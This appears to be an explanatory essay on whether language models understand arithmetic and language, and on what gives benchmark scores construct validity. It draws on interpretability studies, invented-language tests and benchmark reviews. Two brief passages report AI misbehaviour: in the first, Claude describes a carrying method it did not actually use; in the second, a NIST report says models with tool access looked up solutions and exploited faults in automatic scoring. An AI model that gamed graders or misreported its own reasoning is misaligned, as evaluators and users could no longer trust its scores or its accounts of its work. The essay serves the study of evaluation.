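Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) makes predictions. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies well enough to cut the cable and take one person's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend themselves with some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has never seen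 a bear or a stick.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. A model trained only on text has access only to the words, so they conclude that it can't learn what the words mean. They gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a message from someone asking for help while being chased by a bear, and its replies were useless. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a problem they argued was beyond any pure language model.

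That prediction failed the same year, when GPT-3 reliably added two-digit numbers. The octopus had overheard only two people, so it had much less to learn from than a language model does. Internet text contains a lot of information about the world because people who know about the world wrote it. It describes bears and sticks from millions of points of view and includes many sums with their answers.

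A critic can still say that the model has only learned how people write about bears. Agüera y Arcas answers with the example of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf but wrote vividly about colours, linking yellow with the sun and pink with a baby's cheek. She had learned about colour from other people's words, but she could also feel the sun, which a model trained only on text can't do. Agüera y Arcas expected developers to add images, sound and video to the training data. This is now routine, so Bender and Koller's premise that models learn only from text no longer describes the leading chatbots.

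### Does good prediction require finding the rules?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that training on text should lead to understanding because the best way to predict text is to work out the reality that produced it. In his example, a model that has to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story needs more than a stock guess. It needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot.

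Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain how this argument connects prediction with compression. A string such as ABABAB can be replaced by the rule "repeat AB", because anyone who has the rule can predict every letter. In general, a model M compresses a body of data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the number of bits needed to store the data as it stands, L(M) is the number needed to store the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to store whatever the model fails to predict. L(D|M) is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gave to the actual data, which developers reduce when they train a language model on text.

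Writing out the products of all pairs of four-digit numbers takes over 2 billion bits. A short program for long multiplication takes a few thousand bits and predicts every digit. But a model that could predict only the last digit of each eight-digit product would still save about an eighth of the 2 billion bits. Training on prediction therefore rewards partial rules too, and a model can improve for a long time without finding the general one.

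Queloz and Beckmann have a related objection to treating compression as understanding. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations to three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have compressed Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand. But only Kepler's laws can be used to predict where Venus will be next month, because they capture regularities in how the planets move rather than in how the records were written.

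The question for a language model is which regularities it has found. Some are only about which words often occur together, some are about grammar, and others are about the things people write about. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a good grasp of grammar is already much deeper than a list of common phrases, so a model needn't fit neatly into either "mere compression" or "real understanding".

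They also expect models to understand things in a form that people can't follow, which they call opaque understanding. People favour short, general principles because they have to fit what they know into a limited memory, prove to others that they know it, and teach it. Training for accurate prediction puts little pressure on a model to be simple, so its understanding may predict well but be too complicated for anyone to explain.

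Queloz and Beckmann list several outward signs of understanding, including good explanations, success on hard new cases, and mistakes that follow a pattern. Patterned mistakes are a sign of understanding if the pattern fits a good method, but not if it fits a shortcut. The errors that leading models make on borderline carries suggest a sound method with a weak point. A student who subtracts every irrelevant number in a word problem also makes patterned mistakes, but they come from a shortcut.

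Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, doubt that any amount of good prediction is enough. They argue that human life keeps changing in ways that past data can't capture, so a close fit to that data guarantees nothing about the future. There is indeed no guarantee, but no scientist who generalises from observations has one either. The objection is also weak for multiplication, because its rules don't change.

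### Instructions in invented languages

A model that had learned only which words go together should struggle when an instruction calls for text unlike anything people write. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. Bender and others introduced "stochastic parrot" as a nickname for a language model in 2021. Zimmerman and colleagues target a strong version of the idea, that surface patterns such as the order and co-occurrence of words can explain everything a model does.

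They described the rules of each language in English, gave no sample answers, and collected 50 outputs per model for each task. In the first group of tasks, one prompt asked for an ordinary story. Another also asked for an ordinary story but listed letter pairs that are rare in English. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models merely repeat what they have just read, the last two prompts should have similar effects. The table shows what share of the letter pairs in a typical output came from the list.

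| Model | Ordinary story | List shown, ordinary story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

(For OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the researchers first removed text that was not part of the story. The Llama 3 figures are for the full output.)

Seeing the list had a small effect on the first three models, but being told to use it had a very large one. In a second group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the prompt also said that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, all the models chose less similar pairs.

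The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one task, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz marked the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. Another task had about 17 rules, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a measure of similarity to that answer, with 1 as a perfect match, Qwen3 with written reasoning typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Qwen3 occasionally produced an exact match.

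Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong parrot hypothesis is false, and this seems right for the better models. It is very hard to explain an exact translation under so many unfamiliar rules by saying that certain symbols usually follow others. Some of their other evidence is weaker, because they often count an output as a success if it is closer to the right answer than random strings are. In the easier translation task, a model could do that by copying parts of the prompt.

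They also extend the conclusion to models trained only to predict text, but Llama 3 is the only such model in the study, and its results are the weakest. In the story tasks, instructing it to use the rare letter pairs made no statistically significant difference compared with just showing it the pairs. Llama 3 did better with the doubled verbs and the easier translation. So the study gives good evidence that language models can follow the meaning of a new instruction, but only modest evidence that they can learn to do so from predicting text alone.

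A sceptic can also fall back on the weaker claim that the models use abstract patterns instead of superficial ones. Zimmerman and colleagues don't object to this, since they see no sharp line between the two. They also accept that one can't tell from outputs exactly how a model represents the rules, or whether a model that fails has misunderstood a rule or just can't carry it out.

### How researchers trace a calculation

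When a model answers a question, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers can record all of these numbers, which is more than anyone can do with a human brain, but they don't come with labels. Tracing a calculation usually takes three steps:

1. **Record.** Give the model many similar questions and save its internal activity.
2. **Find a match.** Look for activity that varies with some useful quantity, such as the last digit of a sum.
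3. **Intervene.** Change that activity while the model is running and see whether the answer changes as expected.

Researchers need the third step because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Suppose they think they have found the part that works out the last digit in 36 + 59. They could run the model on 36 + 52, save the activity of that part, and insert it into the run on 36 + 59. If they are right, the model should give an answer that is close to 95 but ends in 8, such as 98. If the answer stays at 95, the part doesn't do what they thought.

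Researchers use the word "circuit" for a set of parts that together carry out a task. Even a successful intervention shows only that a part contributes to the answer, since other parts may do the same job in other circumstances.

### Three accounts of how models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how four open models, the largest of them Llama 3 70B, did arithmetic with numbers that each fit into one token. A few attention heads brought the two numbers and the operation together at the end of the question. A small share of the network's neurons then did most of the calculation, and most of these followed simple rules. One neuron, for example, responded when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180.

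Each rule slightly raises the probability of many answers. A rule that favours answers in the 90s and a rule that favours answers ending in 5 both support 95, though neither could pick it out alone. When the researchers switched off the neurons for a particular rule, the model lost more accuracy on questions where that rule applied than on other questions. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised sums or one general algorithm.

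In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how three medium-sized models added whole numbers below 100. The models represented each number partly as a set of positions on circles, like the hands of several clocks. One circle had 100 steps, and the others had 10, 5 and 2. To add two numbers, a model in effect added their angles on each circle.

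The sum 36 + 59 shows why more than one circle is useful:

| | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 100 steps (3.6° each) | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |
| Circle of 10 steps (36° each) | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | 5 |

An error of 10° on the large circle would put the result anywhere between about 92 and 98. The same error on the small circle would still leave the last digit as 5, because the steps on that circle are 36° apart. Together, the two circles give 95. To test this account, the researchers replaced parts of the models' internal activity with values calculated from the circles, and this largely preserved the correct answers. They could not fully work out how the individual neurons carry out the rotation.

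Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia, so the two accounts probably describe the same machinery at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like one rule in a bag when researchers study it alone, but it could also be responding to one position on the circle of 10 steps. Researchers can therefore look inside a model and still disagree about how to interpret what they find.

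In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computations inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, used it to map how its components influenced one another, and checked the main findings by intervening in the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths, one that estimated the answer at roughly 92 and another that computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combined the two to get 95.

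When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't what they had seen the model do. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to add in one step because training rewarded correct predictions.

This is a problem for the oral examination that Turing recommended, because an examiner would take that explanation as evidence of how the model adds. It also makes a good explanation weaker evidence of understanding. But people also often give confident, mistaken accounts of why they did something, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 review of psychological experiments found. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by rounding 59 up to 60 might still describe carrying the 1 if a teacher asked. The model's false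 account of its method doesn't mean that it can't add, or that it doesn't know the school method.

### Good predictions of orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and his colleagues tested whether a good predictor discovers the law behind its data. They trained a network of the same general type as a language model on millions of simulated planetary orbits to predict a planet's next positions from its past ones. Its predictions became very accurate, even for solar systems outside its training data.

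Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun:

force = G × (mass of the sun) × (mass of the planet) / distance²

Gravity between two bodies is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. The researchers trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting this force. If the network had already been using something like Newton's law, it should have learned the task easily and extended it correctly to new cases, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they found one that made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

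They concluded that the network had learned shortcuts specific to its task. This is direct evidence against the strongest form of Sutskever's argument, since the network predicted the data extremely well without finding the law that produced it.

The network may still have understood something about orbits. Kepler also predicted the positions of planets without Newton's law, and his own laws don't mention forces. The training didn't require the network to represent a force, because a description of each orbit's shape and timing would have been enough. The new task also tests what the network can easily learn next, so it might not reveal a law that the network had stored in an inconvenient form.

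The difference would matter if someone used the network for a new purpose. Newton's law also applies to falling apples, tides, and a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway to Mars. A network that only continues familiar orbits would not help predict the spacecraft's path, and no one could tell this from its excellent scores on planets.

### Can a patchwork of rules be a real ability?

A model that relies on a "bag of heuristics" can still be reliable, even if the bag holds only a few simple rules. Suppose a model always gets the last digit of a sum right, and its estimate of the total is never off by more than 4. Only one number within 4 of the estimate can have the right last digit, so by combining the two, the model will correctly add all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. It could do this even if it had seen only a few hundred of those pairs in training.

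The same two rules would be useless for adding 20-digit numbers, because an estimate would have to be accurate to about 19 digits. The model would need further rules for the middle digits, or would have to write out the sum column by column. So the method is a real ability within a limited range, and knowing the method helps to predict where that range ends. A perfect score on two-digit sums could not reveal the limit, because the school method would produce the same score.

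The method doesn't have to be a human one either. A pocket calculator adds in binary, and we still say that it can add. Claude's path for the last digit uses a small stored table of results such as 6 + 9, but children memorise the same table. Block's machine seems unintelligent because it stores whole replies that someone else thought of, whereas Claude and the child use stored facts as steps in working out an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude also used its stored result for 6 + 9 outside ordinary sums, for instance when working out the year of a journal volume, which is good evidence that the ability carries over to other tasks.

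These findings may not hold for the leading models of 2026. Vafa and colleagues' network had about 109 million weights and wasn't trained on physics textbooks. A current chatbot can state Newton's law and use it in a calculation, whether or not it could have discovered the law from orbits alone. Most of the models in the addition studies were also small by current standards, and a larger model may use a more general method, or several methods at once. But size alone doesn't guarantee that a model will apply a general rule. When Vafa and colleagues gave a similar force problem to large commercial models from 2025, the predictions didn't follow Newton's law either, although the law must have appeared many times in the models' training data.

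Tracing is also much harder outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues could trace the model's computation satisfactorily for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of which were short. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token requires a separate pass through the network. For a legal essay or a difficult proof, researchers can check a few suspected steps, but they still have to judge the model mostly by what it writes.

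## What must a test have before its score supports a claim about ability?

Researchers can rarely trace how a model reached an answer, so most claims about ability rest on test scores. How strongly a score supports a claim depends on the claim as well as the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

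Anyone can check the claim about the textbook by giving the system the questions. Salaudeen and colleagues call something directly measurable, like accuracy on those questions, a criterion. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, which people can't observe directly and have to infer from what the system does. The further the claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people use it to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for tests of things like personality, which no instrument measures directly.

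### Four kinds of evidence

A test has **content validity** if its questions cover the whole range of the ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models. Contestants can't use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

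**Convergent validity** means that different tests of the same ability rank test-takers similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks of social bias often ranked the models differently. The ranking on gender questions in one benchmark, BBQ, was closer to the ranking on BBQ's race questions than to the ranking on another benchmark's gender questions.

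**Discriminant validity** means that a test agrees less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. The bias benchmark BBQ has problems here too. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning benchmarks than to their ranking on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that developers publish with a new model.

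Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks of each kind agreed among themselves. So a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence of reasoning as distinct from knowledge. Stronger models may simply be better at both, so the tests may not be at fault. Low agreement between tests can also be harmless. The Apgar score for newborn babies adds up five signs that needn't occur together, and "bias" may similarly combine several things that needn't occur together.

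The way researchers mark a test can matter more than its subject. In one comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement between the benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

A test has **predictive validity** if its score predicts success at something outside the test. In the randomised study of medical advice, scores on examination questions largely failed to predict how well people would do with a model's help. Researchers can also check predictive validity against hospital records.

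### Checking a medical benchmark against hospital records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tried this with MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing examinations. For each question, they took the right answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and searched a large teaching hospital's records for ten patients whose doctors had written that answer in their assessment and plan. Then they tested seven models on the questions and the patients' cases. The last column below counts only cases matched to questions the model had answered correctly.

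| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Cases matching its correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

The figures in the last column are at most 14 points higher than those in the column before it, so a correct MedQA answer is only weak evidence of how the model will do on related cases. If MedQA predicted clinical performance perfectly, the last column would be close to 100%.

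Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the MedQA and hospital scores as modest, but the figures in the table give about −0.06, or about 0.2 without GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the hospital notes. Seven models are too few to make either figure reliable.

The low hospital scores have several possible causes. Unlike MedQA questions, a patient's notes don't list the possible answers, and they contain many irrelevant details. The matching was also crude, because two patients can need the same drug for different reasons. Finally, the records show the doctor's decision, which is not always the best one.

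More broadly, the researchers propose that hospitals run such checks themselves and publish only the results, so that no patient records have to leave the hospital. Developers could then choose the benchmarks that best predict performance in hospitals like those they sell to. This seems practical, and it would quickly provide the larger samples that the first experiment lacked.

### What 445 benchmark papers left out

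Bean, who also led the study of medical advice, and his colleagues examined how often benchmark creators provide evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts read those and selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

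The experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was for, where its questions came from, how the researchers scored it and what they concluded.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave no definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| Gave a definition, but a contested one | 47.8% of the definitions |
| Took all their questions from whatever was readily available | 12.3% |
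| Took some of their questions that way | 27.0% |
| Made no comparison with people | 67.6% |
| Used no error margins or statistical tests | 84.0% |
| Offered no evidence of construct validity | 46.6% |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete tasks from real life. The review's percentages are approximate because the experts didn't always agree. On 46 papers that two of them read, they scored 0.52 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

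Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to anyone who creates a benchmark:

1. Define what it measures, including what it leaves out.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. If the questions come from an older test, report that test's weaknesses.
5. Check for contamination, and keep some questions private.
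6. Report error margins.
7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Explain why the score supports the conclusion.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Its creators said it tests informal reasoning, but a model also has to read the problem and do the sums. The creators gave their own model a calculator for the sums. Bean and colleagues would prefer the model to answer with an expression, such as 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, and let the marking software work it out, so that everyone tests under the same conditions. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics problems, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning.

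A benchmark may be sound even if its paper leaves something out, and following the recommendations doesn't guarantee a good one. The Winograd schemas had carefully defined conditions and a known level of human performance, but models could still use shortcuts.

### Separating ability from size

Convergent and discriminant validity depend on correlations between tests, which are hard to interpret because larger models do better at almost everything. Two tests with nothing else in common will still agree if both reward size. Kearns proposes a statistical model that takes this into account. In simplified form, it has two parts:

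ability = weight × log(model size) + the model's own strength or weakness

adjusted test score = sum of (loading × ability) + quirks of the test

The loading is how much the test depends on that ability. Each ability has its own weight, so some abilities can grow faster with size than others. The last term in the second line accounts for whatever affects only one test, such as confusing instructions. Without it, we would have to count these effects as differences in ability.

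The adjustment corrects for guessing and for the fact that scores can't go above 100%. If g is the score from pure guessing, it is essentially

log((score − g) / (1 − score))

If each question has five options, the score expected from guessing, g, is 20%. A score of 60% then becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.8 and 90% becomes 1.9. The gain from 75% to 90% counts for more than the gain from 60% to 75% because improvement gets harder near the top.

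Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects that people swap. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, so size explains only some of the correlation.

An ordinary analysis of the unadjusted scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns thinks this factor is mostly a stand-in for a language model's size, though some earlier researchers had interpreted such a factor as general intelligence. In the new statistical model, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. They seem to correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, judgements about meaning, and keeping track of many steps.

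However, a version that adjusted the scores but ignored size found almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split mainly because of the adjustment, which weakens the case that the factor only reflected size.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a new task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that does not account for quirks and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The new model was more accurate than the rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the average improvement came from a single task.

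The method is a sensible way to check whether a group of tests measures one ability or several, but it can't yet show that a particular test is valid. The names of the factors are interpretations that Kearns added afterwards. All 19 tasks were also multiple choice, so skill with that format could be mistaken for a broader ability they all test.

### A test of multiplication

Designing a test is easier for a narrow claim, such as "this model can multiply whole numbers". Guidance from a group of ten governments' testing bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything. A good test might go like this:

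1. **State the claim and its range.** "The model finds the exact product of two whole numbers of up to 12 digits at least 95% of the time, whatever their length, if it can write out its steps but has no tools." This claims nothing about 50-digit numbers.

2. **Say what would refute it.** Accuracy clearly below 95% at any length counts against the claim, even if the average is higher. Otherwise, easy questions could hide a complete failure on long ones.

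3. **Generate fresh questions.** Choosing numbers at random below a trillion would make about 90% of them 12 digits long, so the researchers should choose the length first. For each length from 2 to 12 digits, they generate 400 pairs in which the longer number has that length. A twelfth group of 400 has numbers full of zeros and nines, where misplaced digits and borderline carries are likely. A model may remember some two-digit products, but hardly any of the long ones.

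4. **Fix the conditions.** The model may write as much as it needs, and the researchers switch off calculators and programs. They try out different instructions on practice questions, then keep the best version for the real test. The marking software accepts an answer with or without commas.

5. **Test the skills around multiplication.** The researchers also ask the model to copy 12-digit numbers and to add them. If it can't copy a number reliably, its wrong products may have little to do with multiplication.

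6. **Compare with people.** Adults who know long multiplication get the same instructions, paper, no calculator and plenty of time. Each person answers only a few questions from each group. If they get 70% of the six-digit products right, a model that also gets 70% has missed the 95% target, but nobody should conclude that it doesn't know the method.

7. **Keep the answers and scoring code out of reach.** The researchers generate the questions after the developer has finished the model, and store the answers on a computer that it can't access. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the American standards agency NIST, report that models with access to tools have looked up solutions and exploited faults in automatic scoring.

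8. **Read the mistakes.** Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should assess a model's written steps as well as its answer. In multiplication, a program can check every partial product. One slip in otherwise correct working suggests a sound method, while a right answer after nonsensical working suggests that the model got it some other way.

NIST has adopted the principle behind the seventh step on a larger scale. In July 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

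Testing numbers of 13 to 20 digits, which the claim doesn't cover, would also show whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses.

### How many questions are enough?

A test uses a sample of questions, so its score would vary somewhat if the researchers drew new ones. For a score p on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 80% on 100 questions, the square root is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and the margin is about 8 percentage points.

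| Questions | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |
| 1,600 | 80% | 78% to 82% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. If two models score 80% and 84% on separate sets of 100 questions, the results don't show which model is better.

The formula fails for perfect scores, where it gives a margin of zero. If a model makes no mistakes in 400 questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, because a model with that error rate would answer all 400 correctly about 5% of the time.

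In the multiplication test, a model that is right exactly 95% of the time would usually answer between 372 and 388 of the 400 questions in a group correctly. A lower score counts against the claim, a higher one supports it, and one within that range is inconclusive. With twelve groups, though, such a model would have nearly a one-in-three chance of scoring below 372 in at least one of them through bad luck. The remedy is to retest any such group with 400 new questions of the same kind, since the model is unlikely to have bad luck in the same group twice.

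The main resource needed is computing power. GPT-5 used nearly 9,000 tokens per multiplication with maximal written reasoning, so 4,800 questions would take about 42 million tokens at that rate.

The right margin also depends on what the score is for. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Asking the same 100 questions repeatedly will eventually establish how well the model does on those 100, but it can't remove the uncertainty about whether they were unusually easy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly on similar questions in general. A claim about multiplication concerns the wider population, so new questions are more useful than repeated attempts at old ones.

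### Is a reliable score on one's own task enough?

A company that uses a model to read totals from invoices doesn't need to know whether the model understands accounting. To measure the model's accuracy, the company can draw 400 recent invoices at random and have someone check its answers. If 392 are right, the accuracy is 98%, give or take about 1.4 points.

The objection is correct for that company. It has directly measured the criterion its claim is about, so it doesn't need a theory of the model's abilities. NIST (2026) has proposed a framework for such assessments, which organisations can adapt to their own applications.

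The score is reliable only while the work and the model stay the same. If the company takes on foreign suppliers, or the developer replaces the model, the company has to test again. It should also look at the eight mistakes. If all of them came from one supplier's invoices, 98% overstates the model's chance of getting that supplier's next invoice right.

People need a claim about general ability when they can't sample the task in advance. The developer of a public chatbot doesn't know what people will ask next year, and a hospital can't wait for 400 cases of a rare emergency. Regulators can't test every use of a model either, so they have to infer how it will perform on untested tasks from its results on tested ones. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, includes benchmarks among the tools for deciding whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra obligations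 for its developer.

Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a test too narrow to show that a model can reason can still support a more modest claim. One such claim is that the model can multiply numbers of up to 12 digits if it can write out its steps, which covers trillions of multiplications that nobody has tried. A shop that only needs correct totals should let the model use a calculator, and test it with one.
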